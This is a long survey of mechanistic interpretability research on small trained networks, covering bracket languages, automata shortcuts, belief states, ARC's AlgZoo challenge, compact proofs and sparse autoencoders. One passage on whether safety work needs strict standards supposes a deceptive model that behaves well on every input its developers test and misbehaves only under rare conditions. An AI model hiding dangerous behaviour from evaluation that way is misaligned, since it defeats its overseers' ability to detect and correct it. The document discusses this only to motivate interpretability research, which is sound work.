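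The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

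The same change raised the solve rate on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network now failed some puzzles it had previously solved. The network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than recover suppressed solutions. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive would help even where it had never found the answer. The 71.7% figure therefore probably overstates how many solutions the preference for safety had blocked.

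## Brackets, automata and other formal languages

Formal languages are simple enough for researchers to prove things about what a network must contain to process them, which they mostly can't do for legal play in chess or Othello. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. One example is the set of all strings of round and square brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and pairs never cross. It includes ([()]) but not ([)].

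A program can check these strings with a stack, a list that changes only at one end. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list. At each closing bracket it removes the last item, which must be of the same type. A valid string leaves the stack empty.

| Symbol read | ( | [ | ( | ) | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack afterwards | ( | ( [ | ( [ ( | ( [ | ( | empty |

Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly nested brackets. They interest language researchers because phrases and program code nest in a similar way. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (Li, White and colleagues, 2024) adds a stack to the transformer, partly because earlier researchers had argued that ordinary transformers can't learn Dyck languages with several bracket types.

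The problem is easier if nesting has a maximum depth, because a finite automaton can then solve it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads determines its next state:

new state = δ(old state, symbol)

With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 stacks are possible. An automaton needs one state for each stack, plus one for invalid strings.

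Formal languages and transformers both have exact mathematical definitions, so researchers can prove statements that cover every string and every choice of weights. They show that a transformer can do a task by writing down weights that do it, and they find out what a transformer must do by assuming that it never makes a mistake and deriving the consequences.

### Equally good networks with different attention

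In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of proof on the bracket language with limited depth. They asked whether a network needs an attention head that looks at the last unmatched opening bracket. One might expect such a head because, after a closing bracket, this opening bracket is at the top of the stack and is the next to be closed. Earlier researchers had observed this attention pattern and built a transformer that uses it.

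They considered two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. They proved that if such a network predicts optimally for strings of every length, each matched pair must cancel out in the second layer's attention:

exp(s₁) · v₁ + exp(s₂) · v₂ = 0

Here s₁ and s₂ are the attention scores of the opening bracket and its partner, and v₁ and v₂ are their value vectors after subtracting the mean. (The total attention weight doesn't matter, because the next step rescales the result to a fixed length.)

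The proof compares strings such as "([]" and "[[]". The next closing bracket must be round in the first and square in the second, and inserting a thousand extra "[]" pairs into both strings doesn't change this. If each pair added some nonzero vector to the attention output, a large enough number of pairs would outweigh everything else. After rescaling, the two outputs would be nearly identical and the network could not give different answers, so each pair must add nothing.

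Many networks meet this condition, including some whose attention is completely uniform. Suppose each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, which an opening bracket adds and the matching closing bracket subtracts. After "([()]", only the direction for a round bracket at depth one is left, so the MLP can determine that the next closing bracket must be round without the attention head having to find the top of the stack.

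Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most had attention patterns that didn't resemble a stack. Wen and colleagues summed the squared differences between the attention patterns of pairs of networks trained from 40 random starting points. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns. When they fixed the first layer to a simple encoding of type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. The variation among equally good solutions therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the architecture leaves.

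Another theorem concerns any single weight matrix in a sufficiently large transformer with random weights. With high probability, setting some of the transformer's weights to zero in two different ways can produce two networks that have the same values in that matrix but approximate quite different smaller transformers. This works because the large transformer has spare layers that can pass their input on, and the matrix may belong to one of them. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them.

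A tidy attention pattern can be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to copy its input, and some heads attended mainly to closing brackets or to brackets of a particular type. These patterns don't explain how the network copies, because it can pass each token along the residual stream without any attention.

These results show that a network's algorithm can't be reliably inferred from one head's attention pattern or one weight matrix. A network with a stack-like attention pattern may not use a stack, and one with a diffuse pattern may still have a systematic method. The results don't rule out methods that examine how components work together. The cancellation condition, for example, combines attention scores with value vectors and holds for all optimal networks of the type considered, however different their attention looks. Networks that violated it more did worse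 on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and a training penalty for violations improved their accuracy.

Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict circuit-level work such as Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition, which traced the calculation from the embedding to the logits and checked it with ablations. Wen and colleagues' theorems also don't cover probes or interventions on activations.

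### Shortcuts through an automaton

An automaton reads one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A transformer would need about 100 layers to imitate 100 steps of an automaton directly. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that far fewer are enough.

One shortcut is to combine the instructions before working out any state. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two, swap the last two, and then do both again. Applied one at a time, the instructions change the order to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. A transformer can instead merge neighbouring instructions in its first layer. Swapping the first two and then the last two moves the first object to the end, so the four instructions become two identical rotations. The second layer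 merges these into one double rotation, which turns ABC into CAB. Each layer doubles the number of instructions covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 instructions.

Some automata allow a shortcut whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. For example, an automaton can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s by switching between two states at every 1. A transformer can reach the same answer in one layer. Attention spread evenly over all positions gives the proportion of 1s, which together with the length gives their number, and the MLP stores which numbers are odd.

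Liu and colleagues proved that constant-depth shortcuts exist for a large class of automata, but this class excludes the automaton that tracks rearrangements of five objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't simulate that automaton at every input length unless its width grows extremely fast. This limit assumes that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which was a conjecture when they wrote.

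"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports experiments in which transformers with up to 16 layers were trained on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and the paper does not claim that the networks learned the constructions in its proofs.

The networks' mistakes on the parity task suggest that they count the 1s. Accuracy fell when test sequences contained unusual numbers of 1s, as it would if an MLP stored the answer for each count. If half the symbols are 1s on average, only about one training sequence in a thousand has more than 65 of them, so the MLP would have almost no examples to learn from beyond that point. An automaton would not have this problem, because it never represents the count.

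Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Unfamiliar position vectors, which may also be why chess models failed after 150 moves, explain only part of the drop. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the positions during training so that the network saw all of them, it did better on long sequences but still made errors. They got perfect accuracy by training a transformer to write down each intermediate state and to favour recent tokens, which makes it work step by step.

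### Two ways to track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside transformers to see which shortcut they learn. In most experiments, they started with Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on text. They then trained it on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to give the current order after each rearrangement.

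To see where the calculation happens, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, replacing the activations at the first few positions of one layer. The number of positions they had to replace to change the final answer grew exponentially with depth, because information about the first rearrangement had moved further along the sequence in deeper layers. The doubling shortcut predicts this growth, whereas a step-by-step method would move the information only one position per layer.

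Some models combined this method with a parity check. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps. The example above has four swaps, so the final order must be ABC, BCA or CAB, which rules out half of the six possible orders before the model has combined any of the swaps. In these models, a linear probe could read the parity from fairly early layers, and some attention heads attended to the odd rearrangements. In the other models, a probe could read the parity only from the last layer or not at all.

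Models with and without the parity check were both accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. Those without it were generally more accurate on longer sequences. In models with the check, parity stayed correct at lengths where the full order was already wrong, which supports the view that they compute the two separately.

Two training runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce different methods. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned the pure doubling method after training on text and the parity method when trained from scratch. Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity then used the parity method, while those that first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the pure doubling method.

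Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same examples, can learn either method. This is a problem for strong universality, the idea that similar networks learn the same circuits. However, the evidence identifies each method only in outline. Li and colleagues stress that a model could match all the patterns they looked for and still use a somewhat different mechanism.

### Counting brackets

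When a string has only one type of bracket, every symbol on the stack is the same, so a program can use a counter instead. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on this language and on three others that mix two, four or six types. In the mixed languages, each type must balance, but pairs of different types may cross, so ([)] is valid. A program can recognise these languages with one counter per type.

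The networks learned to predict which symbols could come next. Probes, including linear ones, read the value of each counter from the activations with high accuracy, while probes trained on random labels did no better than chance. The same method detected the counter in a transformer compiled from a program known to solve the one-bracket task.

This is weaker evidence of a learned stack than the title suggests. The counter's value is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and any attention head that spreads its weight evenly carries most of the information needed to calculate it. A control with random labels can't rule out that a probe does the rest of the calculation, much as probes could recover the board from the move list in Othello without flips. The network also doesn't need the exact value to predict valid symbols, only whether each counter is above zero.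 Tiwari and colleagues don't claim that the networks use what the probes read.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states according to fixed probabilities and produces a token with each move. Unlike in the previous tasks, where the input fully determines the state, an observer can only infer the state by tracking how probable each one is, given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this list of probabilities a belief state and tested whether transformers represent it.

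One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three phases a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It could be the fixed 1 or the random digit, which is 1 only half the time. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so the next token will be the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, and the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

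In general, each token x updates the belief η, a row of probabilities, by Bayes' rule:

new η = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entries of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ are the probabilities of producing x while moving from one state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. (Beliefs that keep recurring correspond to the causal states of computational mechanics.)

When a process has three hidden states, each belief about them is a point in a triangle. For one such process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to find a plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression no longer recovered the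 fractal.

The picture doesn't show that the network represents more than its next-token prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that beliefs and next-token probabilities in Mess3 are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can tell them apart.

Shai and colleagues' other main experiment avoids this problem. Its process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but not for later ones. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for next-token probabilities. The network therefore keeps information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. However, the linear regression recovered the whole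 belief only from the activations of all layers together.

It isn't inevitable that the encoding is linear, because someone has built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without one. Shai and colleagues also didn't test how their networks update beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked this out for one-layer networks trained on Mess3. Exact updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. Attention instead adds up separate corrections:

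approximate belief = starting belief + sum of the changes that each token would cause on its own

Older tokens count for less, because the hidden state has had more time to change. For one version of Mess3, the theory predicts that a token's weight falls to 55% of its previous value with each step back, and the trained network's attention closely followed this curve. The approximate beliefs after attention form an intermediate fractal, which the MLP turns into the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention weights, value vectors and intermediate fractal from the process itself, so their results are much stronger evidence for a mechanism than a probe alone could give.

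Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six language models with roughly two to nine billion parameters. Without further training, they gave each model 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by a hidden Markov model. They had designed 30 of the 40 processes, so the models are unlikely to have seen those before. After the models had adapted to a process, linear probes at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the correct belief.

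Replacing the part of the activations that encodes the belief with the encoding of an unrelated belief made predictions much worse, but patching or steering it to a suitable belief kept them about as good as before. This suggests that the models use this information. The results were weaker for the smallest model, which predicted no better than a rule based only on the latest token on ten of the 40 processes. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. The experiment shows that training on ordinary text can produce a tidy representation of synthetic input, but it doesn't test whether the models represent ordinary text in this way.

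### Two theorems suggested by attention

Most researchers in this area study networks trained on tasks that people already understand. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead used a small transformer to learn about the task, and proved two mathematical results after looking at its attention patterns.

Coxeter groups are groups built from reflections. The one in the study, Ã₂, describes the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. Every symmetry is a sequence of reflections in the three sides of one triangle, so if you number the sides, you can write it as a string such as 121. Two identical adjacent digits cancel. In addition, 121 has the same effect as 212, 131 the same as 313, and 232 the same as 323. A symmetry can therefore have several shortest strings. Mathematicians use the one that comes first in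 dictionary order as its normal form.

The task was to predict which digits can start, or which can end, a shortest string for a given symmetry. For 121, the answer is 1 or 2 in both cases, because 212 is a shortest string for the same symmetry. Grigsby and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four heads and about 800,000 parameters on normal forms of up to 36 digits. Its test accuracy was close to 100%.

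When the network predicted endings, the positions that mattered most were an even number of steps from the end. This suggested the first result:

- A shortest string of at least two digits can always end in its own last digit. The only other possible ending is its second-to-last digit, which is possible exactly when some digit reappears two places later, starting from a position that is odd if the string's length is odd and even if it is even.

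A pattern at the beginning of a string can affect how it may end. For example, in the string 12132, the digit 1 is in positions 1 and 3, and both position 1 and the length 5 are odd, so 3 must also be a possible ending. Replacing 121 with 212 gives 21232, and replacing 232 with 323 then gives 21323, which ends in 3.

For beginnings, 44% to 51% of the final position's attention went to the first six digits, compared with 17% if it had been uniform. This led to the second result:

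- The first six digits of a symmetry's normal form completely determine which digits its shortest strings can start with.

The authors got the idea of where to look from the network, but they formulated and proved both statements without its help. They think experts probably already know the results, although they found neither stated explicitly in the literature.

To further support the second result, they trained networks that saw only part of each string. Accuracy stayed near 100% when only the first five digits were visible, but fell below 70% on test strings when those five were hidden. This confirms that the beginning contains nearly all the relevant information, but it doesn't show that six is the right number or that the original network uses the rule.

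The network makes a prediction after every digit, and only 2% of the partial strings in the main test set were absent from training, so high accuracy alone would be weak evidence that it had learned a general rule. But in a run where 16.3% of the partial strings were new, the network got all the new ones right. Both attention patterns also appeared in all four training runs, unlike the patterns in Wen and colleagues' bracket networks.

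Grigsby and colleagues averaged attention patterns and did not trace a circuit, so their evidence is the kind that Wen and colleagues warn against. That is harmless here because they used the patterns only to form conjectures, and their proofs are valid whatever method the network uses. How the network solves the task remains unknown. Grigsby and colleagues suggest looking for a circuit that implements the finite automaton already known for this group.

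## Tiny networks that still lack a complete explanation

Researchers lack complete explanations even of networks more than a thousand times smaller than Grigsby and colleagues' transformer. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to verify that AI systems are safe, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not reached the same understanding of one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

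All of ARC's worked examples are recurrent networks, like the one Rangamani trained on modular addition. They are still relevant to transformers, because ARC's standard for an explanation applies to any architecture and because language models can easily do the same tasks. ARC argues that anyone hoping to understand a language model fully would first have to find networks like these easy to understand. However, a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and in *Competing with sampling* ARC expects this reuse to make even random recurrent networks much harder to analyse than random MLPs. A recurrent network with 432 parameters may therefore be harder to explain than its size suggests.

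### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by deduction from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example conveys the idea. Suppose a network outputs a number for each of 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a structural reason for it, and the estimate should change only when someone finds that reason.

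One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling for the same amount of compute. If a network's true accuracy is p, the expected squared error from N random inputs is

p(1 − p) / N

For a network that is 95.3% accurate, estimating the accuracy from 10,000 samples gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that, with suitable hints about a network's structure, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over the resulting networks.

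The other way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise remaining given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different, at one bit per yes-or-no fact. The second measures how surprising the network's behaviour would still be to someone who knew only the explanation.

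ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed into two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
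| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, all 256 outputs being true is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads. An OR gate is true for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR makes the result much less surprising. The facts in the last row imply that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true, which fully explains the result.

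ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the weights. That number can't exceed the bits needed to store the weights.

### Ten parameters

The smallest worked example reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and reports which is second-largest, which here just means the smaller one. It has two neurons, whose activations a and b start at zero. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always right and easier to follow than the trained one. At each number x, it computes

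new a = ReLU(x − a + b)

new b = ReLU(−x + a − b)

If the numbers are 3 and 5, then a is 3 after the first step and 2 after the second, while b stays at 0. The logit for the first position is a − b = 2 and the logit for the second is b − a = −2, so the network correctly picks the first. In general, one neuron ends up holding the difference between the numbers, and the active neuron indicates which number is smaller.

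The trained network's weights have the same signs, but they don't balance exactly. The difference between its logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls into. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove the answer is right. The other two contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers. The coefficients there agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the numbers are very close. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

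The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 from comparing coefficients in four regions, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about this much optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but ARC did not measure the optimisation separately.

Checking regions one at a time works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but the analysis again led to a better handmade version, with 99.99% accuracy.

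### Running maximums in the 432-parameter network

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 approximately follow these rules, in which n₂ and n₄ are their previous activations:

new n₂ = n₂ + n₄

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

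| Number read | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 (largest before this number) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Neuron 4 (how far this number exceeds it) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sum (largest so far) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the running maximum. When the network reads 0.3, for example, its value is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but ignores the second-to-last number, here 1.2, so its value is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Neuron 1 ignores the third-to-last number.

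Maximums that leave out one number are useful for this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. In the example, neuron 6 compares 0.3 with 0.5, which is the second-largest of the first three numbers. The network still has to compute the position of that number.

ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums with 99% accuracy. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be using this exact design. ARC's analysis describes five of the trained neurons. Most of the other 11 have many more strong connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade network. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. As a result, ARC has no good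 estimate of the network's accuracy and has challenged others to find one that matches sampling.

### Attempts on the challenge

Keane, a commenter on ARC's post, extended the analysis by studying which ReLU neurons are active at each step. For a given pattern of active neurons, the network's remaining operations are all linear and can be combined into a single matrix. Keane found that the network behaves quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

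This needs a separate matrix for every pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, or 90 matrices for a network with 432 weights. The calculation also leaves out the other eight numbers. When Keane set those to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The analysis therefore covers a simplified task and can't explain why the network gets 4.7% of ordinary lists wrong.

ARC has since made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for MLPs with random weights that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method was more accurate than sampling over a wide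 range of compute budgets for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations, but it was often slower in practice because ARC hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

The method relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and someone would have to specify which ones the method tracks. ARC has also launched a contest, again for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs it, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and says that current methods break down as networks get deeper.

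### Explanations that guarantee a minimum accuracy

The compact proofs that Wu and colleagues applied to group networks are a stricter test than ARC's because they must guarantee a minimum accuracy with less work than checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced the method, reports results for 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to into the output.

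| Method of proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The method in the second row works because attention takes a weighted average. The network must be right on a mixed list if it is right on every simpler list that has the same largest and last numbers and takes its other numbers from the mixed list. This reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation further lowered the proven accuracy much more, even though the mechanism is about as simple as any in this field.

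The guarantees are loose because every explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. For example, a single pattern describes the network's attention scores well. But when the researchers approximated each of the matrices that produce those scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

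The guarantees still give some indication of how good an explanation is. When the method of proof was the same, they tended to be better for networks whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

ARC funded this work but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. It instead makes mechanistic estimates by assuming that irregularities are unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. ARC reports that one such estimate for the same task came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, the estimate comes with no guarantee and may change when someone finds more structure.

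### Several explanations for one network

A network can also have too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, rather than a transformer. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

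The network is small enough to search for circuits almost exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of it in every combination and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then counted the ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit that were consistent with its activations, and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and then looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate results. A match counted only if changing those neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses.

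These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little evidence for ruling out explanations. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to four. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons.

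Part of the problem is that a circuit can pass the test even if the researchers haven't explained the parts they removed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving those parts out. ARC's standard is similarly demanding, because an estimate of the whole network's accuracy has to allow for everything that affects the output. ARC's standard doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, since two different accounts could lead to equally good estimates.

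### Whether safety work needs this standard

ARC released *AlgZoo* during a debate about whether interpretability should aim for full understanding or for practical results. Critics can reasonably object that its standard is stricter than safety work needs. Researchers can estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy by running it a few thousand times. Partial explanations can also be useful. Researchers can predict how Othello-GPT's moves will change when they edit its internal representation of the board, without knowing how every neuron contributes. Méloux and colleagues note that several competing explanations may be acceptable if they all help people predict or control the network.

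ARC's main reply is that sampling fails for rare events, which may matter most. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately with about three million inputs in total. Sampling would also fail to expose a deceptive model that behaves well on every input its developers try. An explanation that covers typical inputs but ignores small errors would be of little help, because those errors could include the dangerous behavior.

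This reply justifies a strict standard for rare or hidden behaviour, but not for every question about a model. ARC also doesn't require that people understand the explanation. It says an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce good estimates. Such an explanation might not give researchers the insight that most interpretability work aims for. Researchers may also have learned something useful about a network even if their explanation fails ARC's test.

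The evidence that such estimates can detect rare events comes from random networks. With about as much compute as it takes to draw N samples, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For trained networks, the method would also need a way to find the structure that training creates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

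## Testing interpretability tools against known answers

ARC's challenge tests how well people can explain a network. Researchers also use networks with known answers to test their tools. If a tool misses something they know is in a small network, they have less reason to trust it on a language model, where they usually can't check its results.

Many of these tests concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers use SAEs to search for a network's features, the separate properties it represents, without having to choose and label them first, as they must with a probe.

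### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network trained on another network's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + b)

rebuilt x = W₂f + c

Each column of W₂ is a direction of length 1, and the matching number in f sets how much of that direction to add. Each such pair is one SAE feature. Training minimises

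loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖ + λ · (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that a description using few directions will use the same directions as the network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild every vector perfectly and still fail to separate the features the network uses. Suppose an Othello network stores "my disc on C4" and "my disc on D4" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the two always occur together. Two separate features would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty, which sums the activations. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the combined feature.

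### Board features in Othello and chess

In early 2024, researchers trained their own Othello network, whose moves were legal about 95% of the time, then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on its activations. Linear probes could detect 180 of the 192 combinations of square and label with an AUROC above 0.9. The SAE had equally accurate features for only nine of the 180. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which doesn't require keeping track of flips.

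The count rose to 33 after the researchers moved to an earlier layer and stopped forcing the SAE to use the same weights for encoding and decoding. Another team reported results very similar to the original ones on Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. Some other features were also interpretable, including one that fired when the discs on F2 to F6 were all white, the kind of combination the penalty favours.

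In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures that treat such combinations differently. For coverage, they find the SAE feature that best detects each property on a list, such as "my knight on f3", and average the F1 scores. Board reconstruction pools the features. A feature counts as a detector of a property if the property is present at least 95% of the time the feature fires. The property is then predicted to be present whenever any of its detectors fires, and the score is the F1 of the resulting board.

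Suppose the knight is on f3 in 100 positions. One feature fires in the 60 that also have a pawn on e4, and another fires in the other 40. Neither fires when the knight is not on f3. The better feature fires in 60% of the cases, so its F1 is 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75, which is the coverage score for this property. Together the two features cover every case, so reconstruction is perfect.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer of eight-layer networks. The table gives the best scores.

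| Measure | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs therefore captured most of the board, but few of their features matched a single square and piece. The chess results are somewhat uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives lower scores than the table does, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

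The scores also depend on which squares count. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces that were still on their starting squares. When they included these pieces, the reconstruction score for an SAE on the first layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52, even though probes find very little of the board in that layer. The SAE could reconstruct most of an early board just from how far the game had gone.

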